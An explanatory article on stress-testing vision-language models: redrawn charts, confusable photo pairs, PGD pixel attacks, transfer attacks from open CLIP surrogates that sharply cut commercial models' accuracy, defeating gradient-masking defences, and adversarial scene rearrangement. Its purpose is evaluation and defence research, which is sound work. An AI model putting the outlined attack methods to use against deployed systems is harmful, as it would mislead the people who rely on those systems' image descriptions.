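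| Benchmark | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |

On ChartMuseum, changing the charts' data lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the drop was statistically significant for seven of the nine models. On ChartQA, accuracy fell by only three points. On CharXiv, the models did slightly better on the new charts than on the originals, but no model's change was statistically significant. A good score on one version of a chart therefore does not always mean that the model will do worse on others.

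On CharXiv, the models found the redrawn charts easier than the originals, which seems to have hidden a small drop in accuracy when the data changed. Compared with redrawn charts that kept the original data, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Seven of the nine models did worse, while GPT-5.4 improved from 75.7% to 80.3%. One likely reason the redrawn charts were easier is that they are sharper. Jiang and colleagues tested this on ChartMuseum with five GPT models, which scored 51.4% on the originals and 53.5% on the redrawn charts. The difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the width and height of the redrawn images by a quarter.

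When models had answered the original chart correctly, their accuracy on the new charts was 89.8% on ChartQA, 62.5% on CharXiv and 51.2% on ChartMuseum, averaged over all 15 models, including six open-source ones. Part of the shortfall from 100% arises because some of the original correct answers were lucky or depended on small visual details. After answering an original ChartMuseum chart correctly, the models answered a redrawn chart with the same data correctly 78% of the time (744 of 959 cases). Measured from 78% instead of 100%, the drop when the data changes is about 27 points instead of 49.

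The corresponding figure for the redrawn CharXiv charts is 83%, so there too the models often failed on new data after solving the original. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they also solved many new versions of charts they had originally got wrong.

Memorised answers could explain some of the failures. A model that has memorised the published answer should repeat it when the data changes. After solving an original ChartMuseum chart, the proprietary models wrongly repeated their old answer on 9.4% of the new versions and gave a different wrong answer on 32.7%, so more than three quarters of the errors were not repetitions. Even the repetitions may have other causes, such as missing a small difference between two bars.

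New data can also make a question harder. One ChartMuseum question requires finding the month in which a line peaks. The original chart labels that month on its axis, but in one new version the peak falls on an unlabelled month, which the reader has to infer from its neighbours. Of the models shown for that example, only GPT-5.4 answered correctly. The researchers checked all the ChartMuseum charts redrawn with the original data and judged 138 of 142 questions about as hard as before, but this check did not cover the charts with new data. Some of the 12-point drop may therefore reflect harder charts. When the data changed, accuracy fell least on questions that could be answered from printed text, and fell more on those that depended on comparing lines, areas or other marks.

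Randomness explains only part of the failures. Jiang and colleagues ran the ChartMuseum test twice more with the five GPT models. In 321 cases in the first run, a model answered the original question correctly but failed on at least one of the ten new versions. In 216 of those cases (67.3%), the same thing happened in both later runs, although not necessarily on the same version.

### Pairs of similar photographs

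Photographs are harder to vary because no program can redraw them with new contents and calculate the answer. *NaturalBench* (2024) instead searched existing collections of captioned photographs for pairs that models confuse, mainly using CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a caption fits an image. Two photographs became a candidate pair if either one scored higher with the other's caption than with its own, or if either caption scored higher with the other photograph than with its own.

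In one collection, this produced about 2,000 pairs. About 800 were dropped because a caption could describe both photographs. ChatGPT then used the captions to write two questions for each remaining pair, with opposite answers for the two images. Two people checked every combination of question and image, and only those with an agreed answer were kept. The English benchmark has 7,600 such combinations.

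Each group in *NaturalBench* has two images and two questions, which make four combinations. In addition to ordinary accuracy, the benchmark uses three stricter scores. Question accuracy requires the right answer to a question for both images, image accuracy requires the right answers to both questions about an image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the yes/no combinations right but scores zero on all three stricter scores.

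| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

The gap between o3 and people grows from 11 points on ordinary accuracy to 37 on group accuracy. Much of this increase comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model was right 86.1% of the time and its errors were independent, its group accuracy would be 55%, almost exactly o3's score.

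GPT-4o scored 39.6%, below the 44% that independent errors would predict. One reason may be that it tends to give the same answer for both images. Since the correct answers differ, this always produces one right answer and one wrong one, which spreads the errors over many groups. Question accuracy was consistently lower than image accuracy across the models tested, which fits this explanation.

The *NaturalBench* scores describe performance on photographs that are easy to confuse, not on photographs in general. The benchmark did not select questions based on the tested VLMs' answers, but it did search for pairs that CLIP confuses, and many of the open-source VLMs use a version of CLIP to process images. The pairs may therefore be especially hard for those models.

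The models often had more information about the images than was clear from their answers. In a further test, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, and moved the threshold for choosing between them so that each group of four answers had two of each kind. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. It had often given the correct answer a higher probability for the right image than for the wrong one, even when its final answer was the same for both. But this adjustment requires all four combinations at once and the knowledge that the answers are balanced, so it can't be used for a single question about a single photograph.

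## Small pixel changes found by gradient search

A gradient search uses the tested model to find tiny changes to an image that would make it fail, whereas the tests above use images fixed in advance. The altered image looks much the same to a person, so the correct answer doesn't change, but a model that was accurate on the originals can lose most or all of its accuracy.

### How the search works

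A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these numbers by 255 so they range from 0 to 1.

The search needs a limit on how much it may change the image. This is usually the L-infinity limit, which caps the change to any single value. If δ is the list of changes and ε is the limit, then ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Many researchers set ε to 8/255, which lets the search raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. It may change all 150,528 values at once.

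The search also needs a loss, L, a number that rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. For a VLM, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With x as the image and y as the correct answer, the task is to find

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The gradient of the loss indicates, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it in a method called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

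xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))].

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step, α, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat, often hundreds of times.

PGD may miss the most damaging change, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several small images and found that the peaks it reached all had similar loss values. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

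### Why accurate models can have errors nearby

A model's decision boundary separates the images it gives one answer from those it gives another. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) links the distance to this boundary with the errors a model makes under random noise.

Suppose a model classifies an image correctly. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value, many times over, and let m be the share of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the model errs when it exceeds the distance d to the boundary. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives m = Φ(−d/s), and therefore

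d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m).

For an error rate of 1% and s = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. The typical length of the noise is s√n, where n is the number of colour values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this is 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8. The model is right on 99% of the noisy copies, but there is an error about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

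These straight-line distances can be converted into pixel changes. If all the colour values matter equally for reaching the boundary, changing about 15% of them by a single step out of 255 is enough. The length of the noise grows with the number of pixels while the distance of 0.23 stays the same, so the difference between them is greater in larger images.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several image classifiers. Most of the distances were close to the predictions. For one photograph of a panda, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at s = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A VLM chooses each piece of its answer from a fixed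 vocabulary, much as a classifier chooses a label, so the same geometry may apply to it, but Ford and colleagues tested only classifiers in these experiments.

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary. If a model errs on a share m of the noisy copies, with m below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. In the example, this distance is 0.23. For a given m, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far from the noisy copies as any shape can.

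The theorem does not imply that any error lies near the original image. If a model errs only on images more than 38.96 away from the original, the theorem still applies, because about 1% of the noisy copies lie that far out. The evidence that real classifiers have errors close to clean images comes from experiments.

### Results on open models

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) ran the search on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters. They used 1,000 items from each of several benchmarks, including OK-VQA and VizWiz, where the model answers questions about photographs, and COCO, where it writes captions. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people.

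| Limit | OK-VQA accuracy | VizWiz accuracy | COCO captions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.72% | 17.94% | 84.01 |
| 1/255 | 1.92% | 3.05% | 9.59 |
| 4/255 | 1.14% | 2.06% | 1.69 |

Human captions shuffled at random among the images score about 3, so at 4/255 the model's captions scored lower than captions written for unrelated pictures. At 1/255, it described a line of elephants as a kitten. OpenFlamingo was already a weak model, but stronger ones failed too. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images from VQA v2. Its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 26.3% under one attack at 8/255, and to zero under a stronger combination of attacks at the same limit.

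Adversarial training can reduce the problem. Developers run the search during training and teach the model the correct answers for the altered images. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA a vision encoder trained in this way on a very large collection of images and captions. Average accuracy on four VQA benchmarks fell from 54.5% to 51.9% on clean images but rose from zero to 25.9% under the combined attack. Further adversarial training of the rest of the model raised accuracy under attack to 30.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by another 2.5 points. A LLaVA with the ordinary encoder still scored zero under attack after the same further training.

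### Attacks transferred to closed models

Companies do not give outsiders the gradients of closed models such as GPT or Claude. An adversary can instead prepare the image on open models, called surrogates, and hope that it also works on the closed model. The adversary usually starts with a source image and a target image of something else, then searches for a small change to the source that makes several open vision encoders, such as CLIP, represent it as similarly as possible to the target. The adversary then gives the altered image to the closed model.

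Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three CLIP encoders to alter 300 images from VQA v2, with pixel changes limited to 16/255. They then asked six commercial models ordinary questions about the images.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 69.6% | 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 45.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 67.6% | 22.3% |
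| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 10.3% |

Most other transfer studies ask the model to describe the image. A judge, usually another language model, compares this description with the model's description of the target image and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. A description that matches neither the source nor the target is wrong but counts as a failed attack, so the success rate is not an error rate.

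By this measure, newer models remain vulnerable. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues tested three of them at 16/255, with reasoning off or set to low. On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded 36.8% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5. On ObjectNet photographs, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%, respectively. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across five models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

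The size limit matters a great deal. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, obtained these success rates on 100 pairs of images, with a threshold of 0.3:

| Limit | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Nie and colleagues' average success rate on captions from six commercial models fell from 81.4% at a limit of 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. Shahgir and colleagues tested a weaker version of their attack on six open models and saw a steeper drop, from 69.0% to 25.4%. Transfer at the usual limit of 8/255 is therefore possible but much less reliable than a search on the model itself.

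The measured success rate also depends on the threshold and the judge. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the bottom row of the table to 69%, 59% and 31%. The lower threshold may be better, because its results agreed closely with human judgments. In a check of 300 descriptions from a version of the attack that did not query the closed models, the majority of three annotators counted 77.7% as successes, while the automatic method counted 79.3%. When Shahgir and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-6.1 Terra, the average success rate of their strongest attack on the open models rose from 76.2% to 85.3% on the same descriptions.

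### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

A failed search may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Two earlier transfer attacks succeeded on only 9% and 20% of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's images with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made it look far more robust than GPT-5. Their own attack first covers parts of the image and records how a VLM's answers change, then concentrates the pixel changes where the answers were most sensitive. It succeeded on 64% of images when they used an open VLM for this step and 70% when they used Claude itself. The same attack can also give very different results in different tests. The one that reached 9% in their test reached 42.8% on Claude 4.6 in Nie and colleagues' test, despite the latter's stricter threshold.

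Gradient searches are commonly stopped too early. Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of search steps on 100 COCO images, with pixel changes limited to 1/255. They ran one search for any bad caption and another for a specific sentence they chose.

| Steps | Caption quality (CIDEr) | Chosen sentence produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
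| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

A tester who stopped after 10 steps would have concluded that nobody could make the model produce the chosen sentence. Even 5,000 steps may not be enough to find the worst case.

Sometimes the results show that a search was weak. On TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, Malik and colleagues' single attack left LLaVA with 6.2% accuracy at a limit of 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Their stronger combination of attacks lowered accuracy at 8/255 to zero.

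Both the single attack and the combination use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps. The combination first runs Auto-PGD against several accepted answers to each question, because a search against just one may push the model towards another correct answer. It then sets aside the items the model already gets wrong and attacks the rest again with more precise arithmetic. The combination's score therefore depends less on the weaknesses of any one search.

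A defence can also hide the gradient without removing the errors. For example, suppose a system rounds colour values to a few levels before the model receives them. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Larger changes could still make the model fail. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three kinds:

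- Shattered gradients do not exist or are incorrect, for example because part of the calculation is not differentiable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to be useful, often because the defence runs a network many times in succession.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. It also presented ways round each of the three kinds. For instance, an attacker can get round a defence that uses randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

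Testing a defence with random noise takes little compute and needs no gradients. If the defence moves the decision boundary away from an image, the model should usually make fewer errors under noise as well. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, including image compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under noise. Testers also use a list of five warning signs of masked gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass this checklist and still appear robust because its gradients are masked.

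Some defences of VLMs have run into the same difficulty. Earlier researchers had reported that adding a warning about altered images, or a random string, to the prompt made a VLM more robust. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their combined attack and found only marginal gains for the standard model. Adding random noise to each image before the model receives it worked much better, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, but it did not help against an attacker who knew the whole defence and adapted to it.

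### Whether such changes matter in practice

One objection to these tests is that such changes almost never arise by chance. In the flat-boundary example, if all colour values matter equally and each moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the chance of crossing the boundary is less than one in ten trillion. A change about a fiftieth of that size would cross it if it pointed in the right direction. A random search within this limit would almost certainly find nothing, and ordinary users are very unlikely to meet such an image, but they could easily meet a new arrangement of familiar objects.

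The search nevertheless measures how close the decision boundary is, which also affects more ordinary errors. Ford and colleagues plotted slices through the space of images and found that an error caused by random noise and one found by PGD lay in the same connected region. Adversarial training against small pixel changes also made their classifiers more accurate on noisy and blurred images. But it lowered accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, so robustness to small pixel changes does not reliably predict robustness in general.

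Rarity also doesn't protect a model when someone wants to make it fail. Schlarmann and Hein describe a third party who publishes an altered image so that an honest user's model will describe it falsely. The motive can also be benign. Shahgir and colleagues mention protecting faces in photographs, keeping images out of AI training, and making CAPTCHAs harder for machines to solve. These people often cannot know which model will process the image, so they depend on transfer, which so far works best at 16/255.

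## Rearranging a scene until the model errs

A gradient search keeps the scene and changes the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. A tester can instead change the scene, by moving the objects, the lights or the camera, and render a new picture. The result looks like a picture a camera could have taken. The tester needs only the model's outputs, so the method also works on closed models. But usually no gradient connects the model's answer to an object's position, so the tester has to learn by trial and error which changes cause mistakes.

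### Choosing each test from earlier results

Shu and colleagues call a search of this kind an adversarial examiner. Theirs adjusted nine features of a rendered picture to mislead two image classifiers. Its goal is to find

(1/N) × Σᵢ maxₛ L(f(g(zᵢ, s)), yᵢ).

Here zᵢ is a 3D object, yᵢ is its correct label and s is a setting of the nine features. The renderer g turns the object and the setting into a picture, f is the classifier, and L is the loss, as in a gradient search. An ordinary test averages the loss over random settings. The examiner searches for the worst setting for each object, just as worst-case accuracy uses the worst version of each item. It tries a setting, records the loss, and uses the results so far to choose the next.

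Shu and colleagues built two examiners. One uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. A small neural network picks the nine features one after another, and training makes it more likely to pick settings that confused the classifier. The other uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. This model predicts the loss for each untested setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and the examiner favours settings where both are high. The table shows the average probability that the classifiers gave to the correct label.

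| Rounds of search | AlexNet, reinforcement learning | AlexNet, Bayesian | ResNet34, reinforcement learning | ResNet34, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 60.1% | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 43.6% | 68.6% | 54.9% |
| 300 | 18.9% | 30.0% | 38.9% | 48.1% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 25.4% | 13.1% | 45.6% |

After 100 rounds, reinforcement learning had achieved almost nothing, while the Bayesian examiner had found some weaknesses. By 500 rounds, reinforcement learning was far ahead. The best method therefore depends on how many rounds the search runs. The comparison may favour reinforcement learning, which learns from batches of 32 pictures and so may have used many more pictures per round.

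Testers can check a search against a weakness they already know about. Shu and colleagues trained a ResNet34 only on pictures taken from within 30 degrees of the horizontal, then let the examiner use any viewpoint. For a can, the failures it found included two large clusters, one of views from above and one of views from below, both of which were missing from the training pictures.

Newer simulators make such searches easier to set up. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one built on a modern game engine to test Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images. Its examiner moved the camera around an object and earned more reward the less the model's outline overlapped with the true one. The paper shows failures on common objects but gives no failure rates, so it is hard to say how weak the model is.

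### A two-player game on CLEVR scenes

Mouselinos and colleagues applied the idea to visual reasoning in *Measuring CLEVRness*, which treats the test as a game between two players. One is a model that answers questions about CLEVR's computer-generated scenes, and the other is an adversary that moves the objects to make the model change its answer. The adversary has access only to the model's answers, not its gradients or probabilities.

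The adversary receives the question and the scene graph, CLEVR's list of the objects in the image. For each object, it chooses one of seven displacements along each of the two axes of the floor. Each object therefore has 49 options, and a scene with ten objects has 49¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, combinations. The adversary cannot add, remove or recolour objects.

Two automatic checks decide whether the new scene is valid:

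- The program attached to the question runs on the new scene graph. If the correct answer has changed, the scene is invalid.
- The scene must follow CLEVR's own rules for placing objects. They must stay within the usual area, keep a minimum distance from one another, and have at least 200 visible pixels each.

Without the second check, the adversary learned to stretch the scene until everything looked small. The models then mistook large objects for small ones. These were real errors, but the scenes were unlike any in CLEVR, so the errors showed little about the models' reasoning on in-distribution images.

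If the scene is valid, the software renders it and asks the model the same question again. The adversary then receives a reward:

- +1 if the model's original answer was correct and its new answer is different
- +0.1 if the original answer was wrong and the new one is different
- −0.1 if the answer stays the same
- −0.8 if the scene was invalid

The large penalty for invalid scenes discourages the adversary from producing them. The small reward for changing a wrong answer lets it learn even when it has not caused a new error.

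The adversary learns with an actor-critic method. One part of its network, the actor, gives a probability to each possible displacement and draws from these probabilities. Another part, the critic, predicts the reward for the scene and question. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is called the advantage, and training minimises

−advantage × log(probability of the chosen moves).

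Training makes moves more likely if they earned more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if they earned less. The critic meanwhile learns to predict rewards more accurately. Each game consists of a single rearrangement, so the adversary does not have to plan ahead.

Mouselinos and colleagues trained separate adversaries on random groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions with their images, and did 30 runs for each group size. They measured each adversary's success on the same questions it had trained on. This is acceptable because the adversary is not the system under test. Its training is a search for as many failures as possible on those questions, so it does not need to work on others.

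### How much accuracy the adversary removed

The researchers tested seven models. Six answer questions from images. The seventh, the State-Input Transformer, reads the scene graph directly. These are the results for the adversary that also reads the scene graph:

| Model | Accuracy on CLEVR | Average, groups of 10 | Average, groups of 100 | Average, groups of 1,000 | Worst group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
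| SAN | 72.1% | 61.8% | 66.1% | 70.2% | 28.0% |
| RN | 93.2% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 90.5% | 47.0% |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 83.9% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 48.0% |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 77.0% |
| IEP | 96.9% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 48.0% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 69.0% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 60.0% |

MDETR, the most accurate model, can therefore look fragile or fairly robust, depending on the column. Its accuracy fell to 60.0% in the worst group of 10, but only to 93.7% on average in groups of 10 and to 98.5% in groups of 1,000.

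The 60.0% is MDETR's accuracy in the worst of 30 runs of ten questions each, where the adversary broke four answers. If every answer independently had a 6% chance of breaking, the adversary would usually break two or three answers in the worst run, for an accuracy of 80% or 70%. It would break four or more in the worst run about 6% of the time. MDETR's worst result is therefore somewhat more extreme than chance would suggest, but much of its distance from the average comes from picking the worst of 30 runs.

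Accuracy on ten questions has to be a multiple of 10%, but most of the other figures in the last column are not. The researchers apparently multiplied the model's accuracy on the whole dataset by the share of answers that stayed correct. FiLM's 48.0%, for example, is about half of its 96.2% on the whole dataset, which suggests that the adversary made it err on five of the ten questions.

The averages and the worst cases also need different starting points. A random group of 10 questions may happen to be easy or hard, but over many groups the average accuracy before any rearrangement should be close to the accuracy on the whole dataset, so it makes sense to compare MDETR's average of 93.7% with 99.7%. The worst case is a single group, so it should be compared with that group's own starting accuracy. MDETR had answered all 10 questions in its worst group correctly, so its accuracy there fell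 from 100% to 60%. The choice of starting point matters more for SAN, which started at 80% in its worst group but scores only 72.1% on the dataset.

In *Visual and Language Reasoning in Deep Learning Models*, Mouselinos (2025) compares the worst groups with accuracy on the whole dataset and describes MDETR as dropping from 99.7% to 60.0%. He adds that all the models fell well below the human baseline of 92.6%. This is true of the worst groups of 10, but TbD and MDETR stayed above the baseline on average. In groups of 1,000, every model did so except RN, which fell to 90.5%, and SAN, which had started below the baseline.

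The models lost less accuracy in larger groups because the adversary's task was harder. All the groups came from the same dataset, so the questions in the larger ones were no easier, but a single adversary had to learn damaging moves for 1,000 scenes and questions instead of 10. The averages for groups of 10 are therefore the better guide to how many correct answers a thorough search can overturn, though they give only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. They are also less precise. The average drop for MDETR in groups of 10 had a p-value of 0.021, while the p-values in the larger groups were below 0.001.

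The choice of adversary mattered as much as the size of the group. Mouselinos and colleagues repeated the test with an adversary that read the image instead of the scene graph. In groups of 10, it did not turn any of MDETR's or TbD's correct answers into wrong ones. SAN lost 11.4% of its accuracy and RN lost 7.2%, both less than with the scene-graph adversary. The models and rules were the same, so the weaker search had made MDETR and TbD look more robust than they were.

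### Random rearrangements and further training

To test whether the adversary was needed, Mouselinos and colleagues tried moving the objects at random. They used a group of 10 questions on which the adversary had already succeeded and allowed up to 5,000 valid scenes per question. The random search caused no loss for MDETR or TbD and losses of 0.2% to 0.7% for the other models. The adversary caused average losses of 5.1% to 14.2% in groups of 10.

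The small percentages are hard to interpret, because one broken answer out of ten would already be 10%. They may be averages over repeated runs or come from counting individual scenes. The zeros are clearer, because if 5,000 random scenes contain no failure, the failure rate for that question is probably below 0.06%. The adversary therefore found arrangements that random testing would rarely produce.

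Training a model on the scenes that fooled it might make it more robust. When Mouselinos and colleagues tried this with RN, its robustness improved only marginally and its accuracy on the original CLEVR fell slightly. Adversarial training against pixel changes has worked considerably better on some VLMs, so one attempt with one older model is weak evidence that the approach cannot work for rearranged scenes.

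Mouselinos and colleagues also asked how much training a model would need if it could see a large share of all possible arrangements. To make this manageable, they used scenes with two to four objects on a 7 by 7 grid. Two objects can be arranged in 2,401 (49²) ways and three in 117,649 (49³). With four objects, they kept one still, which again gives 117,649. They used between one and ten questions, each requiring one or two reasoning steps. They trained RN, FiLM and TbD on part of the arrangements and tested them on the rest, using ten random splits of the data.

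The models needed more training examples as the number of objects and, especially, the variety of questions grew. Developers therefore probably couldn't protect such a model by showing it nearly every arrangement, since a full CLEVR scene can have about 8 × 10¹⁶ of them. A model can reach high average accuracy without seeing them all, but removing the last few failures that a search can find is harder. MDETR reached 99.7% after training on CLEVR's 70,000 images.

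In the thesis, Mouselinos draws a more optimistic lesson from the experiment, reporting that training on a mixture of simple and complex questions produced more robustness from fewer examples than training on simpler questions alone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that more varied questions required more data. The three models learned only from these small artificial datasets, and a VLM already trained on a vast number of other images may need far fewer examples.

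### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

A model can fail on a rearranged scene because it misidentifies an object or because it reasons incorrectly about objects it has identified. Mouselinos and colleagues looked for evidence of both.

The State-Input Transformer is the most informative case because it receives the exact position, shape, colour, size and material of every object, so it cannot misread an image. It still lost 7.7% of its accuracy on average in groups of 10. FiLM and IEP, which have almost the same accuracy on CLEVR but do read images, lost 12.7% and 13.0%. Reasoning errors alone can therefore cause substantial losses. The comparison does not show what share of the other models' errors came from reasoning, because the models differ in more than their input.

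The adversary also used a different approach against this model. It tended to place the objects close together, perhaps because questions about what is left of or behind something then depend on smaller differences in position.

For the models that read images, the researchers examined a few examples of internal processing before and after a rearrangement that made the model err. TbD turns each question into a program whose steps highlight parts of the image. The program depends only on the question, so it stayed the same, and the highlighted areas also stayed the same until the final step. In one example, that step highlighted a grey cube irrelevant to the answer. In another, the question asked about "other" objects, but the model focused mainly on the object it was supposed to exclude.

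SAN and FiLM also focused on the wrong objects after the rearrangement, but it was hard to tell whether they had misperceived the objects. MDETR still identified every object correctly in the examples shown, which suggests that its errors came after that step. These examples are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs.

Another test used a separate object detector trained on CLEVR. It found the same objects with the same attributes before and after every rearrangement the researchers checked, and people could still answer most of the questions, so the altered images were not unusually hard to read. But the tested models might still have misread images that the detector could read.

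Questions about counting and existence were the most vulnerable. Mouselinos and colleagues attribute this to the many reasoning steps such questions often involve. Counting also requires the model to find every relevant object, so perception errors could also explain the pattern.

### Searching rendered car interiors

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) presents ISU-Test, which uses a similar search to find car interiors that a VLM describes incorrectly. Carmakers want such models to detect, for example, that a driver is holding a phone or has not fastened the seat belt. Photographing every combination of people and objects would be slow and expensive, and early in development the car may not exist yet.

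ISU-Test describes a scene with 19 features, including the driver's height, weight and expression, the position of a phone, the direction of a child seat, the luggage and the lighting. Software renders the scene, and the VLM answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about it. The correct answers are known because the scene was built from these features.

The fitness function gives each scene a score that guides the search. With cᵢ = 1 if the VLM gets feature i right and 0 if it does not, the score is

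F = Σᵢ wᵢ × cᵢ.

The weights wᵢ reflect how much each feature matters. The driver's gender and expression, a cola bottle and a cola can each have a weight of 0.05. Eight others, including the seat belt, the driver's phone and the presence of a child, each have a weight of 0.10. The weights add up to 1, so a VLM that gets everything right scores 1. (The published formula also divides by the number of features, but the thresholds described below only make sense without this step.)

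The search looks for scenes with a low F. It also uses a second fitness function, which measures how much a scene differs from earlier ones, so that it does not keep producing slight variations of the same failure. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of scenes over many generations:

1. Create a population of random scenes and discard impossible combinations.
2. Render each scene, question the VLM and calculate the two fitness values.
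3. Make new scenes by crossover, which combines the features of two existing scenes. For example, a new scene might take its driver from one and its luggage from the other.
4. Apply mutation, which changes individual features, such as switching the seat belt from fastened to unfastened.
5. Correct any conflicts, such as a child and a suitcase in the same place, and replace duplicates with random scenes.
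6. Keep a fixed number of the best scenes for the next generation, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The oracle then classifies each scene as a pass or a failure. Under the strict version, any mistake is a failure (F < 1). Sorokin and Friedl also report results for lower thresholds. At 0.8, a scene counts as a failure only if the VLM makes mistakes on features whose weights add up to at least 0.2, such as the seat belt and the child seat. The table compares the search with random scenes made from the same features.

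| System | Any mistake, search | Any mistake, random | F ≤ 0.8, search | F ≤ 0.8, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, light version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, guided search raised the failure rate about 1.6-fold under the strict oracle and about 10-fold at the 0.8 threshold. Guidance helps less when failures are common, because random scenes already reveal many of them. It made no difference for MoonDream2, a small model with about 2 billion parameters that made serious mistakes on every scene. For GPT-5-Chat, 3.8% of the scenes from guided search scored 0.7 or lower, while random search found none.

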